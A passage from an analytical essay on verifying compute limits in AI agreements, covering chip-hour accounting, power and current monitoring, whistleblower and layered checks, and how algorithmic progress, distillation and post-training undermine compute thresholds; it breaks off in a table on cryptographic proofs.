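Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, it still has to work out what they did. Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to do this:

| Mechanism | How it helps | What it depends on |
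|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of declared work | Confirms that the work took place as stated | Access to code, and a data centre that both sides trust |
| Comparing power use with an approved workload | Indicates whether a chip is still doing that workload | Temporary access to code, and patterns that are stable and hard to imitate |
| Limiting communication between groups of chips | Makes it impractical for the groups to train one large model together | Training continuing to need heavy communication |
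| Adding a secure processor to each chip | Records or restricts what the chip does | Both sides trusting the processor and its tamper-proof enclosure |

After using some combination of these methods, a data centre would argue that it has too few unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart admit that this argument is not trivial to make.

Showing that no undeclared training took place is difficult partly because the same number of chip-hours can produce very different amounts of computation. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's useful output can range from below 1% of its peak to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They propose three ways to deal with this variation.

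The simplest is to assume that the company ran its declared work efficiently:

*chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)*

At 40% utilisation, the declared run of 8×10^25 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which is what the developer's 20,000 chips actually used. But if the verifier believes a well-run company could reach 50%, it will accept only 44 million. The other 11 million are then unexplained, even though the developer is honest, and at 50% utilisation they would be enough for another 2×10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help companies reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for a fee, since the companies would save on electricity. However, companies might not want help from a rival government's engineers, even if they would welcome the savings.

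Alternatively, the verifier could estimate the total number of operations from physical measurements, such as power use. It would then have to allow for work that the chips do twice. During training, developers often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them, so the hardware performs more operations than the usual formula gives. The verifier could limit this extra work, but a strict limit would make training less efficient for honest developers.

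A third option is to check that each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic matches what the declared work should produce. This could expose a company that had found a more efficient method than the verifier thought possible, because that method might leave a different pattern.

The verifier must also account for work other than training. When a company runs finished models for customers, repeating some of that work requires stored prompts and answers, which may contain medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or storing a random sample that the verifier selects from fingerprints. Repeating these calculations should be easier than repeating training calculations. Baker and colleagues list six reasons a finished model might give different results when run twice, and a fairly simple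 remedy for each.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems like a good way to measure undeclared computation. It can also sit outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot affect its readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a meter could exclude. Their starting point is

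*power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead*

where overhead is the power a chip draws for everything besides computing. The meter measures only the total on the left, and the same total can come from many combinations of the quantities on the right.

The energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100 chip ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and less on the values being multiplied. Within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If the chip used 1,000 joules for computing in that format, it could have done 4.6×10^14 or 9.1×10^14 operations with the same meter reading. The overhead also varied, from 63 to 96 watts.

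Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as

*β = largest hidden computation the power trace cannot exclude / declared machine capacity*

The declared capacity is the most operations the machine could do during the period in the declared number format. If β is 0, the meter rules out all hidden computation, and if β is 1, it cannot rule out hidden computation equal to the declared capacity. β can exceed 1 because hidden computation could use a number format that the chips process faster than the declared one.

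In the worst case, β was 1.16, even assuming that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work and its number format. This figure is an upper bound because it combines the least favourable value of each unknown quantity, and a real chip might not be able to reach all of them at once. The researchers therefore also built a working schedule, which hid computation equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter alone gives only weak evidence.

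More information can lower the bound considerably:

| What the verifier knows besides the power reading | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also, how much energy that work uses, from repeating it under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Also, that hidden work would use at least as much energy per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
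| Also, that the chip was busy throughout, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

β cannot yet be reduced to 0.34 in practice. To repeat the work under the same conditions, the verifier has to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to observe this from outside. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the server might be able to measure it, because circuits emit radio waves at the frequency of their clock. The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the hidden work would be, and a verifier would have to justify that assumption separately.

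Even 0.059 would be too high for the largest companies. If that figure applied to the million chips in the earlier example, the hidden computation could reach 4.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the threshold. For the developer with 60,000 chips, it would be about 3.5×10^25 FLOP over the length of the declared run, less than half of what a second run would need. Both figures are extrapolations from tests on individual A100 chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data centre, where chips share power supplies and cooling and the operator decides how to divide work among them. They also took readings from a sensor on the chip, and an external meter would add its own errors.

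### Matching a chip's current to its declared work

Electrical measurements may be better at showing whether a chip is doing its declared work than at showing how much work it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on a single NVIDIA H200 chip:

1. Clamp a sensor around one of the chip's power cables and record the current about 200,000 times a second.
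2. Record the chip doing its declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle.
3. Fit a statistical model to these recordings, divided into five-second windows, without showing it any examples of training.
4. Use separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold for how unusual a window must be before the model flags it.
5. Monitor the chip, and raise an alarm when the model flags three out of five consecutive windows.

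The recordings totaled 23.4 hours and included training under five kinds of disguise. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On the day of the monitoring test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

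Most previous work instead taught a classifier to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%, but that detection fell below 50% against some disguises the classifiers had not encountered. Since the new method learns only what declared work looks like, the verifier does not have to predict every disguise. But Kimpson did not test it against the disguise that was hardest to detect in those studies, or against an operator who adapted to the detector.

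The false alarm rate is hard to judge because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The true rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a million chips would set off more than 100,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would need a much lower rate or a way to look for patterns across many chips.

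An alarm also doesn't mean that the chip was training. When the chip ran programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, because nobody had declared those programs. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. When they left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake. Another faulty set of recordings was more worrying, because the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. A quiet monitor is therefore evidence of compliance only if the verifier has tested it. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly check that the monitor reacts to known training. The known training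 should closely resemble hidden training, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss harder cases.

The result is promising, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights. An operator serving many models to many customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

People may know about a hidden training run that no sensor has detected. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports for three leading models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Data centre technicians, suppliers and accountants might also notice signs of a hidden run. An engineer who sees that the company's declaration gives the wrong figures for their own project can help expose a violation by reporting the discrepancy, even without knowing the reason for it.

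A verifier could make reporting safer by holding regular interviews in a building it controls. If every relevant employee attends and all visits are the same length, the company cannot tell who reported something. Financial rewards may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To protect trade secrets, the company and the verifier could agree in advance on what employees may discuss.

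The absence of whistleblower reports is stronger evidence when more people would know about a hidden run. If 300 employees know about one and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If only 20 know, it is 18%, and it would be lower still if the company had chosen them for their loyalty. The number of people who know may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be involved as managers, construction workers and maintenance staff.

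Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its information, which makes other countries harder to convince.

### Can several weak checks be enough?

Baker and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into six layers. If it worked fully, each layer could verify compliance by itself:

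| Layer | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The features, including attestation, withstand attack by a government that owns the chips |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | The devices see enough of the traffic, can read it, and can match it to declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeats of declared work | The verifier can predict what declared work should look like, and nobody has tampered with the sensors |
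| Whistleblower programmes | Someone who knows of a violation can report it safely and chooses to |
| Interviews with staff | The people involved cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find the evidence, and other countries believe it |

Several unreliable checks can add up to a fairly reliable one. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a hidden run and they failed independently, all six together would catch it with probability

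*1 − 0.6^6 ≈ 95%*

The layers can also strengthen each other, because anyone trying to defeat a technical check would probably need help from engineers or technicians, who might report it.

The checks also don't have to eliminate hidden computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest making violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A million chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If the checks limited hidden work to 1% of the chips' capacity, the same run would take most of a year, giving inspectors much longer to notice it.

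The 95% figure depends on the layers failing independently, but some probably would not. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if very few people know about the run. Power meters and traffic recorders would miss a run on chips that nobody has counted, since inspectors would not know where to install the devices. If one hidden run in five had some feature that defeated all six layers, the chance of detection could never rise above 80%.

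The layers also have to cover every place where training could happen. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work in known data centres from work in hidden ones, and a system is roughly as strong as its weaker half. If the checks caught 95% of violations in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a government should plan for a 30% detection rate. Small amounts of undeclared work in each could also add up to a large run, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall threshold.

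More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer raised a false alarm about an honest company in 5% of years, at least one of six independent layers would do so in about 26% of years. Governments would need an agreed way to investigate alarms without treating each one as a violation. Otherwise they might start to ignore the alarms, or honest companies might refuse to take part.

Most of the technical layers are not ready. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers made substantial progress. If governments needed to verify an agreement soon, they would have to rely mainly on inspections, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These might well expose a project that involved thousands of people and a new data centre, but they would be much less reliable at detecting a small, trusted team using a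 few per cent of the chips in a data centre that inspectors already knew about.

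## How better algorithms weaken standards based on compute

Even if a developer hides no other training, staying below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is reassuring only if models trained with less computation are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. It can therefore make it possible to train dangerous models below the threshold, even if the rule and the developer's figures stay the same.

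### The inference behind a threshold

For a compute threshold *T* to be a sound standard, the following has to hold for each dangerous capability *D*:

*if training took fewer than T operations, the model does not have D*

The European Union sets *T* at 10^25 FLOP. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

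Both values now look dated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the European figure reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The American figure, by contrast, looks too high. By Anthropic's account, most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so a rule based only on each model's compute would miss them.

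The effect of algorithmic progress is easy to calculate if it is steady. Let *C* be the least computation with which anyone can train a model that has capability *D*. The inference holds as long as *T* is no higher than *C*. If *C* starts at *C₀* and halves every *h* months, then after *t* months

*C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)*

With *h* = 8, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 1.25×10^25 two years later. By then, a threshold of 10^26 that was right at the start would be eight times too high.

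A regulator can set the threshold low to leave a margin, but the margin runs out after

*t = h × log₂(C₀/T)*

If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a threshold of 10^25 stays sound for about 27 months. Lowering the threshold by another factor of ten would add only about 27 months.

Researchers often express the same idea as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If the developer of the 8×10^25 FLOP model used methods two years newer than those the regulator had in mind, its effective compute was 6.4×10^26, more than six times the threshold. Better algorithms also make compute accounting harder. In the earlier example of a company with a million chips, inspectors had to account for about 97% of capacity over 90 days to rule out a dangerous run, but two years later they would have to account for 99.6%.

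### Should the threshold go down or up?

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments must lower a compute threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Lowering it keeps the standard sound but makes it less complete, because a lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

Suppose that 20 models a year exceed 10^26 FLOP, that each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of models above it by five, and that one model a year is dangerous. With *h* = 8, the regulator has to review about 86 models a year after two years and about 370 after four to find the one dangerous model. At $300,000 for even a limited audit, the annual cost rises from $6 million to about $110 million over the four years. The real increase would be larger, since the number of models above any fixed threshold also grows as companies buy more chips.

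*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by contrast, describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold that should rise over time, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The two proposals conflict because they serve different purposes. A regulator worried about abilities that no model has had before should watch the largest runs, which grow about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a regulator worried about a known ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, needs a threshold that follows the smallest run that can produce it. With *h* = 8, the ratio between the largest run and the smallest dangerous one grows about fourteenfold each year, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

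### Measuring algorithmic progress

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and data:

*loss = A/N^α + B/D^β*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. To account for better algorithms, they made *N* and *D* count for more each year, as if newer models had more weights and data than they did. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range matters to a regulator because a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need 3.0×10^25 two years later if the halving time were 14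 months, but 3.6×10^24 if it were 5 months.

The formula also treats every developer as having equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho also relays a criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

According to Ho and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of that gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. The changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and adding published estimates for changes they could not test still left the total below a hundredfold.

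Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. The researchers compared transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. According to Ho's essay, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to typical 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

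If this is right, the formula with a single *h* is too simple, because *h* depends on the size of the run. This is fairly good news for a regulator worried about small groups with few chips, since algorithms for small runs have improved much more slowly than the headline figures suggest, perhaps only 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10^18 FLOP, ten million times smaller than the EU's threshold, so the value of *h* near the threshold is an extrapolation. The value of *h* also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. For one series of modern models, they calculate that the efficiency gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

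*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) found even slower progress at small scale. Patel and Han took a public training method and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better training methods by a factor of 3.7. The newest method and data together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 per year. Patel and Han expect larger models to benefit less from careful filtering, and say that many improvements in training methods mainly made very large runs possible.

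Estimates based on recent leading models are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale. They estimated how much a model's score rises with compute within three Llama model families, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but the three families gave factors from 1 to 50. In the February essay, Ho's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

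The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute known to have produced a model at each level of capability, and finds that this amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. This approach often relies on a handful of models for each level, so one unusual model can change the result. But the approach comes closest to what a regulator needs for a known danger, because *C* is the least compute with which anyone can produce the capability, not the amount a typical developer uses.

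| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, small runs | 1.57× | 18 months | 4.1×10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1× | 11 months | 2.3×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.25×10^25 |
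| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8×10^24 |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 10^24 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2.8×10^22 to 3.9×10^23 |

The highest and lowest results in the last column differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some of this gap arises because the studies measured different things, so averaging the results would make little sense. Three of the six estimates also come from work led by the same person, so they are less independent than they appear.

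### What secrecy hides

To estimate *h* from existing models, a researcher has to know each model's training compute, capability and release date, but the compute figure is missing for many of the newest models. Ho's essay adds that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

Private methods could let some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for training compute and release date, they found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. At the historical rate of improvement, 2.8-fold a year, a gap that large would take about four years to produce. Efficiency also varied among models from a single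 company, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Some of this difference may come from sources other than better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality data and the use of "teacher" models among a company's private advantages, so a company that looks efficient may have benefited from computation that someone else paid for.

They also found that compute still accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the best model at the end of the period had used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. For a fixed and fairly low score, however, the compute needed fell 50-fold among the main developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included smaller ones. Compute was therefore a fairly good guide to which developer would reach a new capability first, but it was a poor guide to who could reach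 that capability later.

An auditor inside a company could measure the company's advantage more directly by training small models with its current methods and with a public method from a fixed year, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this test could miss gains that appear only in large runs. The test would also expose some of the company's most valuable secrets.

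### When AI speeds up the research

The formula assumes that *h* stays constant, but AI systems are doing more of the research that shortens it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one sign of this. Contributors to OpenAI's coding tool merged a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. If AI assistance merely doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, *h* would fall from eight months to four, and a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need 1.6×10^24 after two years instead of 1.25×10^25.

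A bigger worry is that progress could keep accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies when AI research could speed itself up without more chips or human researchers. One condition is that AI can take over research tasks quickly enough. The other concerns efficiency:

*growth rate of AI efficiency / growth rate of research effort > 1*

When this ratio is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the amount of AI research that the same chips can do, which supplies the effort for the next doubling. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. The rate of efficiency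 progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. The model uses the efficiency of running AI systems, while a threshold depends on the efficiency of training them. Outsiders lack good data on both.

Several things could slow this process. Gundlach and colleagues think that if the largest gains appear only in large runs, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further. It assumes that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, though the paper acknowledges that this is contestable. A strict cap on compute might therefore last longer than the historical value of *h* suggests, but a threshold that only triggers a review would not have this effect. A shortage of training data might also slow an acceleration, but Forethought doubts that it would stop one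 (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026).

A regulator might notice an acceleration in AI progress fairly soon, but with many false alarms. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Real data showed the pace nearly doubling around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared.

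### Capability from outside the main training run

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". According to Ho's essay, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a frontier developer could match that today, a teacher trained with 5×10^26 FLOP could have a student trained with 1.5×10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold. DistilBERT was a small model for analysing text, so the figure may not carry over to the hardest tasks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as one of the main ways models of comparable capability can end up below a threshold.

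A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, because producing the student's abilities took both. The verifier would then have to know which model was the teacher, and a company that trained its model on a competitor's might not know how much compute the competitor's model had taken. A tiny model that a frontier system had taught only to summarise emails would also count as a frontier model.

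Outsiders who estimate training compute from a model's size and pretraining data miss the compute used for reinforcement learning, which a rule that counts all training compute would include. This omission is likely to grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds, in experiments with small models, that reinforcement learning should receive a larger share of compute as the total budget increases.

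Total compute can also mislead, as it does with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have examined the weaker model more closely.

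GPT-5 achieved that score at a high reasoning setting, so some of its advantage came from computation at the time of use. Developers can increase this computation after training by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem. The gains are expensive, since on several benchmarks each equal improvement in performance has required multiplying the amount of written reasoning. But a government or a wealthy company may be willing to pay for them on a few important tasks.

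*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them are based on training compute and none attaches an obligation to computation at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's capability should include both. Adding the two would not work. A model with 500 billion weights needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 10^17 FLOP, a billionth of the American threshold of 10^26. That much reasoning might let the model solve a problem it otherwise could not, but it would barely change the total. If the rule counted every user's requests, a popular and harmless chatbot would pass the threshold after a billion such answers. A better rule would require developers to test a model with as much computation as a determined user could afford, and to repeat the tests when that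 amount rises substantially.

### Can a compute threshold still be useful?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the threshold as an initial filter, which should select models for closer study but not by itself decide what a developer must do. This answers the complaint that many large models are harmless, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to undergo a review. But the filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, so it still needs a low *T*, although a low *T* is more tolerable for a filter than for a ban.

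Sara Hooker made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. Evidence since then supports much of this. GPT-5 overtook a model that used more compute, and the cost of reaching a given score has fallen steeply. But Mertens and colleagues' results for the best models favour Heim and Koessler, at least up to early 2025. In that period, the largest training runs were still a good place to start looking for the next unprecedented capability.

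European law already treats its compute threshold partly as a filter. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing what their model can and cannot do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power is probably more useful than any change to the threshold, but the Commission must first find out about such a model.

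The other common defence is to update the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the figure without a new law, but it is hard to know what the new figure should be. A regulator could express the limit in effective compute, so that it adjusted automatically as methods improved. But two years after the reference date, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 2.5×10^25 at the lowest rate in the table and 3.6×10^28 at the highest. Whether the rule covered the model would depend on which rate was right, and only the developer would have good evidence about that.

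Hooker suggested a threshold that changes as the field does, for example by covering a fixed share of the year's largest models. The regulator would not have to estimate *h*, and the number of reviews would stay manageable. But a model covered one year might no longer be covered a year or two later, when many more people could afford to train an equivalent one. A moving threshold therefore suits a search for new dangers, but it fails for known dangers, which models below the threshold can still pose.

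The American state laws consider company size as well as compute, and apply their strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue limit does not become outdated when algorithms improve. The limit also fits the evidence that the most capable models have come from the companies able to buy the most chips. But as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, more companies below the limit will be able to afford it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* identifies which companies to cover as one of the choices California makes in implementing its law.

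A limit on the cost of training would become outdated even faster than one on compute, because better hardware also lowers the cost. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set a cost limit of $100 million, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware and 3 times from better algorithms. At those rates, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $5 million two years later.

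Triggers based on capability come closest to the real concern. In their auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would have covered GPT-5 however much compute it used. But a model that can help with biological weapons is still dangerous when it is more than a year behind the best, so a regulator would also need a trigger for specific dangerous abilities. Someone would then have to test models below the compute threshold, and capability tests can also go out of date.

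A sensible rule would therefore use several triggers. A low compute threshold could require developers to notify the regulator and run a few inexpensive tests, and the test results and the company's size could then determine who needs a full audit. This should work reasonably well for known companies with large data centres, but no combination of triggers helps with a developer the regulator doesn't know about. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based governance will become infeasible if algorithmic progress does not slow, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

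## How new methods undo evidence and proofs already accepted

As algorithms improve, a compute threshold misses more of the dangerous models trained later. New methods can also undermine what a regulator has already concluded about an existing model, even if the model and its records haven't changed. Suppose that in 2026 a regulator decided that the 8×10^25 FLOP model could not write working computer exploits, because it had failed the tests. The regulator also ruled out a second run of that size, because the connections between the developer's other chips were too slow, and accepted a cryptographic proof that the declared data went into the model. By 2028, new methods could make any of these conclusions unjustified.

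### Getting more out of an old model

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so as people find better ways to use it, a failure on the test becomes weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how large these gains can be. It reviews published techniques of five types: giving the model tools such as a web browser, improving the prompts, adding scaffolding (software that organises the model's work on a task), choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. The techniques help with different tasks, so the paper converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

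Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. A fivefold gain would make the 8×10^25 FLOP model perform like one trained with 4×10^26 FLOP, and a twentyfold gain like one trained with 1.6×10^27 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many organisations that could never train such a model could afford to improve it.

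The estimates come from a review of other people's results on models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now build some of these techniques into their models before release, so applying them afterwards probably gains less. Longer reasoning still raises current models' scores on several benchmarks, though the compute required rises steeply. A regulator would need new measurements before applying a factor of 5 or 20 to a model from 2026.

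A small calculation shows how a failed test can become misleading. Suppose the model wrote a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and the evaluators decided that this was too unreliable to be dangerous. Someone later writes a program that tries out each exploit and keeps any that work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

*1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%*

More attempts would help much less if the model always failed at the same step. The method also needs an easy way to recognise success. A program can check whether an exploit works, but picking the best of 100 laboratory protocols may take an expert or an experiment. Results from tests that a model failed may therefore become outdated faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

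Davidson and colleagues warn that these improvements are hard to govern because so many people could make them. If someone discovers a dangerous new use for a model, the developer can restrict or withdraw it if customers can reach it only through the developer's servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A regulator should therefore rely less on a test in which a model failed to show a dangerous capability when the developer plans to publish the weights.

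### Training over slow connections

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different batches of data. After every step, the groups share their gradients to keep the copies identical. For a model with 72 billion weights, one set of 32-bit gradients takes up 288 gigabytes. Proposals to limit communication between groups of chips rely on training needing this much traffic, while running finished models needs far less.

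Low-communication training lets each replica work alone for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way with 20 replicas. The replicas shared updates every 30 steps, each compressed 146-fold from 32-bit numbers to about two gigabytes. This cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400 (146 × 30) compared with sharing full 32-bit gradients at every step.

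It is uncertain whether the method would work for a leading model. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. A leading data centre might need thousands of replicas, and nobody has shown that the method works with so many. The developers did not compare Covenant-72B with the same model trained over fast connections, so any loss of quality is unknown. However, companies with fast connections have had little reason to develop these methods, so the lack of larger examples is only weak evidence that the methods would fail at that scale.

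If low-communication training works at the frontier, limits on communication will slow hidden training less than a verifier assumed. Conclusions based on accounting for every chip's work would hold up better, because the chips still have to do the computation. The verifier would also have to reconsider past conclusions, because a method that researchers publish in 2028 may be one a company has used privately since 2026.

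Monitors could also regularly erase the chips' memory, which would prevent a hidden run from accumulating results there. This is slow for now. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, provably erasing one rack of chips took about 24 hours.

### What a cryptographic proof assumes

A cryptographic proof depends on some mathematical problem being too hard for anyone to solve in practice. Nobody has proved that the usual problems are hard. Cryptographers trust that they are because many people have tried and failed to solve them, but a new method can suddenly end that trust.

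In a proof about an AI model, the commitments are usually the part that relies on such a problem. Sumcheck relies on chance instead, at least when the verifier picks the random numbers itself, so faster computers or better algorithms do not make a false claim more likely to pass. Xia and colleagues describe three foundations for the commitments:

| Foundation | Problem that has to be hard | Use in proofs about AI |
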